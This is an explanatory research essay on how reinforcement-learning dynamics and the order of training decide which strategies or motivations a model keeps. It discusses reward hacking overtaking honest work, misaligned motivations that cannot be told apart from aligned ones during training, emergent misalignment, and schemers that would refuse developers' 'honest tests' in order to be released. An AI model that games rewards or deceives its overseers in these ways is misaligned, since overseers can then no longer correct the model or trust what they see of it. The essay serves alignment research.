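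$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i-\bar{R})$$

The difference $r_i-\bar{R}$ is the action's advantage, so the action's score changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by how often the model already takes it.

With rewards of 1 for working code and 0 for broken code, the assistant's average reward is 0.4. The score for sorting rises at a rate of $0.3\times0.6 = 0.18$ and the score for the lookup table at $0.1\times0.6 = 0.06$. Both strategies have the same advantage, but the score for sorting rises three times as fast because the assistant uses sorting three times as often. This widens the gap between the scores, so the ratio of sorting's probability to the lookup table's, $e^{z_1-z_2}$, grows.

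Supervised training would have the opposite effect. If developers trained the assistant on correct solutions, half using sorting and half using a lookup table, cross-entropy would change each score by the action's share of the examples minus its current probability. The score would change by $0.5-0.3 = 0.2$ for sorting and $0.5-0.1 = 0.4$ for the lookup table, so the rarer strategy would catch up. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a small test with two correct actions in which the policy gradient favoured whichever was already more likely, and predicts that repeated updates would worsen the imbalance.

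### What the amplification result proves

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a model that chooses among several fixed policies with softmax probabilities $w_i$. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and that the policies don't all earn the same reward. If policies $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest reward and $w_i$ starts larger than $w_j$, the ratio $w_i/w_j$ strictly increases throughout training. The paper also proves that the probability of every policy with a lower reward approaches zero.

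The proof of amplification uses the quantity $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. For two policies tied at the top, the difference between their values of $v$ never changes, while both values keep falling. In the coding example one can set the starting scores so that $v$ is one divided by the probability, which gives 3.33 for sorting and 10 for the lookup table. The difference stays at 6.67, so the ratio of their probabilities is always

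$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1+\frac{6.67}{v_1}$$

This is 3 at the start and grows as $v_1$ falls. The same equations give the whole course of training (time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps):

| Time | Sorting | Lookup table | Broken code | Ratio of sorting to lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| 9 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| 59 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |
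| 520 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 74 |

While broken code is common, both correct strategies increase their share as it declines. The lookup table's share rises to about 12%, then falls when there is little broken code left to replace.

A strictly increasing ratio could still level off, and Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the tied policies share the probability in the end. In this example, the probability of sorting approaches 1. The changes in the three scores add up to zero, so as the score for broken code falls without limit, the sum of the other two must rise without limit. The lookup table's score has a ceiling because $v_2$ can't fall below 6.67, so sorting's score must rise without limit. The shift towards sorting is slow, because each tenfold increase in the ratio takes about a hundred times as long as the one before.

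Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation for the ratio but conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, whatever the optimisation algorithm and with or without an added penalty. This conclusion goes too far because, as Barzdukas and colleagues point out, the natural gradient keeps the ratio between tied policies constant. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. Under this method, the assistant would end up sorting 75% of the time and using a lookup table 25% of the time.

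Developers also often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

$$p_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Two actions with equal rewards then keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference policy, though a weak penalty may take a very long time to restore that ratio. Sinha and colleagues are right that exploration bonuses don't always help. In a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method with such a bonus still settled mostly on one of them.

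### A rival that earns more

Equal rewards are a special case, and Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a toy model to study what happens when cheating earns more reward than honest work. Suppose an assistant can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, while a trick that fools the tests always succeeds. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1.

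If the assistant starts with honest work in 30% of attempts and cheating in 2%, its average reward is 0.26. The score for honest work rises at $0.3\times0.54 = 0.162$ and the score for cheating at $0.02\times0.74 = 0.0148$. The score for honest work rises about 11 times faster, even though its reward is lower, because the assistant tries honest work much more often.

The direction reverses once failures have gone. At 95% honest work and 5% cheating, the average reward is 0.81, which is more than honest work earns. Its score now falls at 0.0095, and the score for cheating rises at the same rate. The reciprocals $v_i$ again make it possible to calculate the full course from the original starting point:

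| Time | Honest work | Cheating | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 12 | 90% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| 330 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,400 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1,440 | 8% | 92% | 0.2% |

An early lead can therefore last indefinitely against an equally rewarded strategy, but it only delays a more highly rewarded one, though the delay can be long. For most of this run the assistant looks reliably honest, and then cheating takes over within a few dozen units of time. Geodesic saw the same pattern in simulations, where runs that had settled on honest work shifted sharply towards cheating if training continued.

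These times depend heavily on the update rule. If cheating starts at 0.2% instead of 2%, the plain policy gradient takes about 120 times as long to reach the crossover. The natural gradient takes about 14 units of time from a 2% start and about 26 from a 0.2% start. The toy model is good evidence that a head start can protect honest behaviour for a while, but not of how long that protection would last in a real system.

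### Luck in the early steps

The calculations so far use exact averages. In practice the model makes a limited number of attempts, and the share of attempts that used a strategy takes the place of its probability:

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\frac{n_i}{G}\,(r_i-\bar{r})$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $n_i$ is the number that used strategy $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\eta$ is the step size. If no attempt in the group uses a strategy, that strategy's score doesn't increase, however high its reward would have been.

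Suppose sorting and the lookup table are equally likely, and the assistant's first four attempts produce one working solution with sorting and three failures. The average reward is 0.25, so with a step size of 1 the score for sorting rises by $0.25\times0.75 = 0.19$ and the score for the lookup table doesn't change. Sorting is now 21% more likely than the lookup table, so it is also more likely to appear in the next group. The lookup table would have this lead if the one success had used it instead.

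In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same balanced start ended up at different strategies, and the spread was wider with small groups and large steps. Chance also affected whether a run ended in honest work or cheating. Some starting points led to honest work under the exact gradient, for that length of training, but sometimes led to cheating when the model happened to sample cheating early.

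Limited sampling can protect honest work as well. If the assistant cheats in 2% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no cheating 72% of the time. With a cheating rate of 0.4%, this rises to 94%. The exact gradient would still strengthen cheating slightly at every step, but a real run might end before the assistant had cheated often enough for training to reinforce it much. A task that the assistant has fully mastered produces no updates, so it doesn't change the mix of strategies.

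### Narrowing in language models

Real language models lose alternative solutions during reinforcement learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss on tasks built to have many correct answers, such as colouring the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents, so rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution. The paper measures diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. This probability doesn't rise merely because a model becomes more accurate.

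Training a model with 3 billion parameters with each of three reinforcement-learning methods on each of five kinds of task reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before this training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number was as low as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to the feedback between probability and practice. Other studies point in the same direction. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained language models from scratch on known mixtures of data and found that reinforcement learning made them converge on one dominant kind of output, which amplified a pattern from pretraining. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds, even with the same data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in theory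 that basic policy gradients reduce diversity in planning, and that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead, mitigates the problem.

One remedy is to save an example of each correct solution the model discovers and keep training on all of them equally. When d'Aliberti and colleagues did this, accuracy and diversity both improved. Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward for each outcome by how often the model reaches it, which removes the advantage of common outcomes. With this method, the model found all four good regions in their grid.

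Both remedies need a program that can distinguish the solutions. That is feasible for graph colourings, but if two motivations lead the assistant to write the same code, checking the code can't show which motivation to preserve.

### Motivations in place of actions

The mathematics is the same if the competing items are motivations rather than actions. In another of Geodesic's toy models, a system has three patterns of thought: an ineffective one that usually fails, an aligned one that usually completes the task, and a misaligned one that behaves exactly like the aligned one in training but usually fails elsewhere. The reward depends only on the result, so the aligned and misaligned patterns are rewarded equally in training.

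To see what follows, suppose that both effective patterns complete 95% of training tasks and the ineffective one completes 5%. Outside training, the aligned pattern still completes 95%, but the misaligned one completes only 5%. Two runs start with a weight of 60% on the ineffective pattern and divide the rest in opposite ways:

| Run | Training tasks completed at the start | Training tasks completed at the end | Other tasks completed at the start | Other tasks completed at the end |
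|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% aligned, 10% misaligned | 41% | 94% | 32% | 91% |
| 10% aligned, 30% misaligned | 41% | 94% | 14% | 9% |

*Invented figures. Training ends when the ineffective pattern has a weight of 1%.*

Swapping the aligned and misaligned patterns doesn't change the reward, so the two runs have identical training curves, and developers couldn't tell them apart from those curves alone. In the run that began with more of the misaligned pattern, performance in training more than doubled, but training made performance elsewhere worse.

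This lead lasts only if the two patterns earn exactly the same reward. If the misaligned pattern were sometimes detected in training and earned slightly less, the aligned pattern would eventually prevail from either starting point, though perhaps only after a very long time.

Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. They cover a single task and a few alternatives, and the dynamics depend on the softmax form. They also assume that training can change only a motivation's weight, not its content. In a real network, training might alter a motivation while strengthening it, or several motivations might contribute to the same action.

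### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can select among whole policies in a real language model. They labelled easy multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", putting the label in front of each question, and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

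Next they applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding the model for correct answers regardless of which name it used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B had the opposite effect.

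The pattern also held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the labels with two different kinds of question. In another version, the characters had no names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on the questions that only the character reasoning in Chinese answered, it began to reason in Chinese on the other questions too, and mostly refused them.

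But this is evidence of selection among policies that the researchers had installed. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining leaves a model with similarly separate motivations. It also doesn't test amplification among equally rewarded strategies, because Alice earned more than Bob on the training questions.

A related experiment comes closer to rewarding strategies equally. The researchers labelled questions with years and used transcripts to install three policies, which answer questions up to 2024 (80% of transcripts), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refuse later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, and the 2025 policy, which had started with the larger share of the two, rose to 81%. Further training on questions labelled 2026 rewarded only the 2026 policy, which rose to 96%.

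This fits the calculations, since the leader stayed ahead of an equally rewarded rival, then lost to it as soon as the rival earned more. But it is only weak evidence that the lead grew. If the 2024 policy had vanished and the other two had kept their original ratio of 3 to 1, the 2025 policy would have reached 75%, not far from 81%.

### How a late starter can win

In the toy models so far, each strategy earns a fixed reward. Real strategies improve with practice. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, allows for this. On each kind of task, or environment, the model's expected reward is

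$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the probability that it reasons about how to get reward, $s$ is how well it does when it reasons this way, and $l$ is how well it does with habits specific to that environment. The difference $s-l$ is the skill gap. While it is positive, training makes reward-seeking more common.

Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, multiplied by a constant called its learnability. With $p$ at 1%, the local habits get 99 times as much practice as reward-seeking, so they can close the skill gap before reward-seeking becomes common. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum reward. Neither approach then gains on the other, so which one dominates depends on what happened before the gap closed.

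In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win from a low start if it starts out more skilled than the local habits and they don't improve too quickly. It can also win without that initial advantage if it learns fast enough to overtake them despite its lack of practice.

Training on many environments can further favor reward-seeking. Working out what a grader will reward may be useful in every environment, whereas a habit such as checking for duplicate customers is useful in few. Suppose training strengthens reward-seeking equally in each of 101 environments, and a fifth of the strengthening in each carries over to every other. The total push toward reward-seeking in any one environment is then 1 + 100 × 1/5 = 21 times what it would be from training on that environment alone. Local habits that don't transfer get no such boost.

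*Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill on average and that it transfers at least as well as local habits do. If it transfers less well, greater diversity could favour the habits instead.

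The model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that practice at one approach doesn't improve the other, and that training covers all environments at once. The post calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, an assistant that has learned to write good code would presumably also write better code when seeking reward, which the post notes would make reward-seeking more likely to win than the model predicts.

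One reader of the post objects that its model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skills, training might simply improve those skills rather than add extra reasoning about the grader. But if reward-seeking removes the need to learn separate habits for every environment, it could be easier to learn, and training could lead to it from almost any starting point.

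Another objection is that other things besides reward-seeking also generalise across environments, such as arithmetic, the same reader's example. An intention to do what the user asked could also apply to nearly every task, so diverse training might strengthen it just as much. *Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking only with local habits, so its analysis doesn't show which of two equally general motivations would win. The post proposes measuring skill gaps, learnability and transfer in small language models built for the purpose before applying its equations to the training of larger ones.

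## Experiments on goals learned in sequence

Researchers can test whether an early goal lasts by training an agent on one goal, then on another, and seeing which it pursues when both are available. Most of the direct evidence comes from small agents in video games and mazes. For language models, a few studies have varied when certain data enter training, and others have examined how narrow training at a late stage affects unrelated behaviour.

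### CoinRun

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal involves only one stage of training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

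Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Other proxy goals took more variation to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a region around that corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

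These experiments vary the data but not the order of learning. Running right is probably easier to learn than looking for a coin, but we can't tell from CoinRun whether the agents kept running right because they had learned to do so first.

### Maze agents trained in one or two stages

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the order in which agents learned goals. Their agents moved through mazes on an 8×8 grid, each containing an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent saw a picture of the maze and moved one square at a time, for at most 200 moves. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that did not reach it.

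The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This produced 108 agents, 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage. The mazes contained only one object at a time, so these agents never had to choose between objects in training.

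The test mazes contained two objects. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 possible objects and therefore 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either. They summarised the results with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose $A$ with probability

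$$P(A\text{ over }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points means that the agent chooses $A$ about 76% of the time.

An agent's choices might not fit any such set of scores, since nothing in training stops it from preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. That average covers a larger set of about 300 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent.

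The average score of all objects with a given feature measures how much that feature attracted an agent. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature guides an agent evidently depends on the features involved and how they look on the screen.

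Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had been part of its goal for 3 million steps. Brown and Young also found that two-stage agents whose first goal included a given feature preferred it more, on average, than agents whose first goal lacked it.

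Old preferences could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. An agent that already heads for red objects does well in the second stage without paying attention to shape. In some such cases the agent's reward didn't drop when its goal changed. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

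As a result, the order of the stages mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Crosses were often much less attractive to an agent if they had been part of its second goal rather than its first. When the goals shared no features, reversing the stages had no strong effect.

This is better evidence for an effect of order than most of the image experiments, because the agents trained on the same two tasks for the same number of steps in both orders. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so a difference between two agents could be due to chance, but the averages over many pairs are more reliable. However, they didn't finish by training both agents on a mixture of the two tasks, so the difference might disappear with further training.

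### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. If $\phi$ lists an object's features, the object's value $v$ and the probability $\Pi$ that the agent goes to it when it is alone in the maze are

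$$v = \phi\cdot Sw, \qquad \Pi = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. The model then simulates each stage of training by following the gradient of expected reward, plus a term of strength $\tau$ that keeps the agent from becoming completely certain:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^\top\phi$$

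The gradient reaches zero when $v = 1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is about 0.70, so each stage continues until its goal has a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

A simplified version makes the effects of order easy to calculate. It assumes that every feature starts with a value of zero and that training on one feature doesn't affect any other. An object's value is then the sum of its colour and shape values. In each stage, the goal's two features share the required increase in proportion to their learning speeds, which in the fitted model are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses.

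An agent trained on red diamonds ends the first stage with a value of 0.81 for red and 0.63 for diamonds. If its goal changes to red crosses, that goal already has a value of 0.81 because of its colour. The second stage only has to add 0.63, with 0.42 going to crosses and 0.21 to red. An agent that starts with red crosses gives crosses a value of 0.95, and nothing in its second stage reduces that value.

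| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Either order, then both tasks mixed until training settles | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

*Feature values in the simplified model.*

The two training orders lead to opposite preferences between crosses and diamonds. But if both agents then train on a mix of the two tasks, their variables reach the same values in the model. Each update moves the variables along one of two directions, one for each task, and only one point they can reach this way gives both goals the required value. In this model, then, order has a lasting effect only if the developers never return to the earlier task. This may not hold for a real network, which has many more ways to solve both tasks.

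The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with versions that ignore part of the training history. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones and grows as they differ more.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to single-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
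|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores every stage but the last | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The first stage clearly matters, because predictions get much worse without it. The order of the stages matters far less on average. A model given the goals an agent trained on, but not their order, predicts almost as well as the full model. Part of the reason is that order can have little effect on many of the agents, since only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis had goals with exactly one feature in common. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

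### Why a preference in a maze is not yet a motivation

A motivation in Mallen's sense involves predicting an outcome. An agent that heads for red objects might be predicting what happens when it reaches them, or it might only have learned a set of responses to red pixels. The Elo scores can't distinguish these possibilities because they only summarise choices.

Such an agent may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and in CoinRun the two components learned different proxies.

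The maze agents also have no information about how their training works or who scores them, so they can't seek reward for its own sake or perform well to gain influence. The experiment therefore couldn't have produced either motivation. It does show that an early stage of training can affect which visible feature guides an agent later. Testing whether an early motivation can affect a later one would require a system capable of having both.

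### When alignment data enter a language model's training

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through midtraining on a smaller set of higher-quality text, and then post-training, which trains it to behave as an assistant. If what a model learns early had an especially lasting influence, text about how AI systems behave should have more effect when used in pretraining than when used later.

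Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used other language models to write millions of documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either an aligned or a misaligned action. They then asked their own models, prompted to act as an AI assistant, to choose between two such actions. One question was whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

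With ordinary training data, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training. Adding documents about aligned AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced this to 9%. On questions that no document had been written to match, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding documents about misaligned AI systems instead raised the overall rate from 45% to 51% and left the rate on the unmatched questions at 40%.

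To study timing, Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 9% of training before post-training), or only in a short extra stage at the very end. Before post-training, the documents changed the model's answers more the later they first appeared, even though the two later versions each used about 500 million tokens of them and the first used about 5.5 billion.

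After post-training, the model that had seen aligned documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one that had seen them only at the end. The difference could mean that what a model learns early survives later training slightly better, but it is small and comes from a single training run of each version. The first model had also seen far more of the documents, and had seen them both early and late in training. No model saw them only at the start, which would show whether the effect of early exposure lasts.

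The documents about misaligned AI systems gave the opposite result. When they appeared throughout training, the model was less misaligned after post-training than one trained on ordinary data, but inserting them late could increase misalignment in a way that persisted through post-training. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work on toxic text to suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no clear explanation for the pattern.

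Geodesic Research, the group behind this study, has since moved away from full pretraining runs because it found that midtraining "can do the job". It also says that alignment has already degraded under reinforcement learning in replications of the work, a stage the original study didn't include. The group thinks researchers have not yet seriously tested how far a good starting point can protect a model during reinforcement learning, and it has begun experiments on this with larger models.

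Results with a different kind of safety data are more complicated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful texts to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and in some versions marked harmful passages with a special tag. They introduced these data at the start of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. Until then, they trained the models only on text that had been judged safe. They trained a fourth model only on such text throughout.

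The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the model's answers and what they tested:

- With ordinary sampling, models that began the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning.
- After further training on harmless mathematics problems, a start at about 20% worked best with ordinary sampling.
- With a method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harm tag, starting at the beginning worked best on most tests. Against automatically optimised attacks, however, a start at 20% or 60% was better even with this method.

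Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of timing. With ordinary sampling, a delay still made models safer, which is more surprising given that they saw less safety data. One explanation Sam and colleagues offer is that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

Starting early did clearly affect the models' internal representations. A linear probe separated safe from harmful text more accurately in models that had seen the safety data from the beginning, especially with the tags. Early training may therefore influence what a model can represent more than how it ordinarily behaves, which would fit the blur and texture experiments on image networks. But these models also saw more safety data, which could also explain the clearer representations.

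Tice and colleagues do cite some evidence that early training has a strong influence. Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to revert to patterns learned in pretraining when they are trained further. But pretraining also uses far more data than the later stages, so its influence could come from the amount of data rather than from happening first.

These results suggest that earlier training doesn't generally have a stronger effect. Late data had the larger immediate effect in one study, and a moderate delay often helped in the other. A cleaner test would train several models on the same 500 million tokens of alignment data, near the start of training for some and near the end for others, and then give them all identical post-training. If the early group ended up more aligned, neither the amount of data nor its recency could explain the difference.

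### Why a narrow lesson can spread

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may endorse AI dominance over humans. Those examples are consistent with at least two lessons, writing insecure code when asked for code or being harmful in general. Inductive bias determines which one the model learns.

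Soligo and colleagues found that models learn the general lesson more easily than the narrow one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as finding that narrow fine-tuning moves a model more readily towards a general misaligned mode than towards behaviour confined to the training topic. One possible reason is that the narrow lesson requires the model to recognise the topic as well as change its behaviour, while the general lesson requires only the change.

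This is direct evidence of an inductive bias, and learning order could also play a part. If a model first learns to be generally harmful, it makes few mistakes on the bad examples, so little signal remains for learning to limit the behaviour to one topic. But if the general lesson takes a smaller change to the weights, training would favour it even if learning one lesson first didn't reduce the signal for the other. Comparing how easily a model learns each lesson doesn't distinguish these explanations.

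The spread is also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the fine-tuning data drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. These correlations are between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best-performing layer of each model, so they overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

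The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code while keeping the content, the model became much less misaligned. Across the models and datasets they tested, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on bad medical advice also had almost unrelated internal directions for misalignment. What looks like one general lesson may therefore be several, each generalizing to whatever the pretrained model already treats as similar.

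In this sense the result does depend on earlier training, because pretraining determines which prompts count as similar. This doesn't show that the order of learning matters, since the same similarities might have formed from the same data in a different order.

Askin and colleagues directly varied the content of earlier training, though not its order, and found that this changed how a model generalised from later training. They pretrained a small language model on artificial tasks, each with two equally coherent kinds of answer, and arbitrarily labelled one kind aligned and the other misaligned. They then trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, and afterwards to give misaligned answers on a single combination of task and topic. The misaligned answers spread more widely from tasks the model had already learned well. For a hard task, they also spread more widely if pretraining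 had included a larger share of misaligned answers.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning, when a model learns in production training to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to Askin and colleagues, filtering out the episodes of reward hacking didn't remove the later misalignment. This suggests that cheating was connected to other kinds of misbehaviour in the model, which is again a matter of inductive bias. To learn about the effect of order, researchers would need to compare models that learned to cheat before their safety training with models that learned to cheat after it.

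Askin and colleagues came closer to a test of persistence when they tried to reverse emergent misalignment in larger models. They took models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned and fine-tuned them again on good answers to one kind of task about one topic. In most cases this brought the rate of misaligned answers on a broad set of prompts close to zero, even when the good answers concerned a different task from the bad ones. Later training therefore overrode earlier training twice, first when bad examples overrode the original alignment training and again when good examples overrode the bad ones. Some of the misalignment may still have remained. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model that passes a broad test could still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original bad examples.

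## The argument from learning order to motivation

As Askin and colleagues' results suggest, a motivation doesn't last just because it came first. For learning order to decide what motivates a trained model, four things have to be true:

1. Several motivations earn nearly the same reward in training.
2. Training produces these motivations at different times.
3. Once a model has one of them, little pressure remains for it to acquire the others.
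4. The motivation that came first survives later training, even as the model becomes more capable.

If all four hold, the model keeps whichever well-rewarded motivation it acquired first. Otherwise the outcome depends on something else, such as a difference in reward or a bias independent of the course of training.

### How well the premises hold

Two motivations earn equal reward only as long as they lead to the same actions on every training task. Varied tasks can therefore eliminate narrow proxies, such as heading right in CoinRun, but they can't separate motivations that all involve working out what the grader rewards and doing it. The developers' intended motivation earns as much reward as these only if the grading is accurate.

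Developers also choose which models to release, and this choice can favor one motivation over another even when both earn equal reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed environment. A model motivated only by reward on the current task should accept if it believes the offer. A schemer should refuse, because it would lose its chance of release by accepting. Developers who discard every model that accepts would therefore remove reward-seekers but keep schemers along with the well-behaved models.

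The evidence that motivations appear at different times is mostly indirect. Networks learn image features and word statistics in a fairly regular order, but motivations are a different kind of thing. The closest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who compared two checkpoints and found that the later one responded far more strongly to what it believed its grader wanted. They didn't establish what had motivated the earlier checkpoint instead.

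There is better support for the claim that an early motivation removes the pressure to acquire others, because it follows from the policy gradient. Suppose the leading motivation earns an average reward of $R$, and a rival that always earns 1 drives a small share $q$ of the attempts. The rival's score then rises at a rate of about

$$q\,(1-R)$$

This is $0.1q$ if the leader succeeds on 90% of tasks, $0.01q$ if it succeeds on 99%, and zero if it always succeeds. So when an early proxy often fails, training still puts plenty of pressure on the model to learn something better.

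The most doubtful premise is that an early motivation survives later training. The maze agents kept some of their old preferences through a second stage of training, but the image networks that had started with an unreliable texture soon came to depend on it. None of these experiments tracked a motivation while the model became much more capable. Carlsmith also argues that if a schemer would behave the same way in training whatever its final goal, reward can't keep that goal from changing. Other pressures, such as weight decay, could move it from one long-term goal to another. The usual reason for a schemer to perform well in training is to preserve its goal, so this drift would undermine its plan.

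### A proxy goal that the model learns to protect

The premises leave open which motivation comes first. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argued that training produces a schemer by default. He assumed that training is so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Such a model could have the intended goal built in, aim at whatever it believes the developers want, or do what they want for the sake of some other goal.

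If training is strongly path-dependent, Hubinger expects it to go roughly as follows:

1. The model picks up proxy goals early on, such as heading right in CoinRun.
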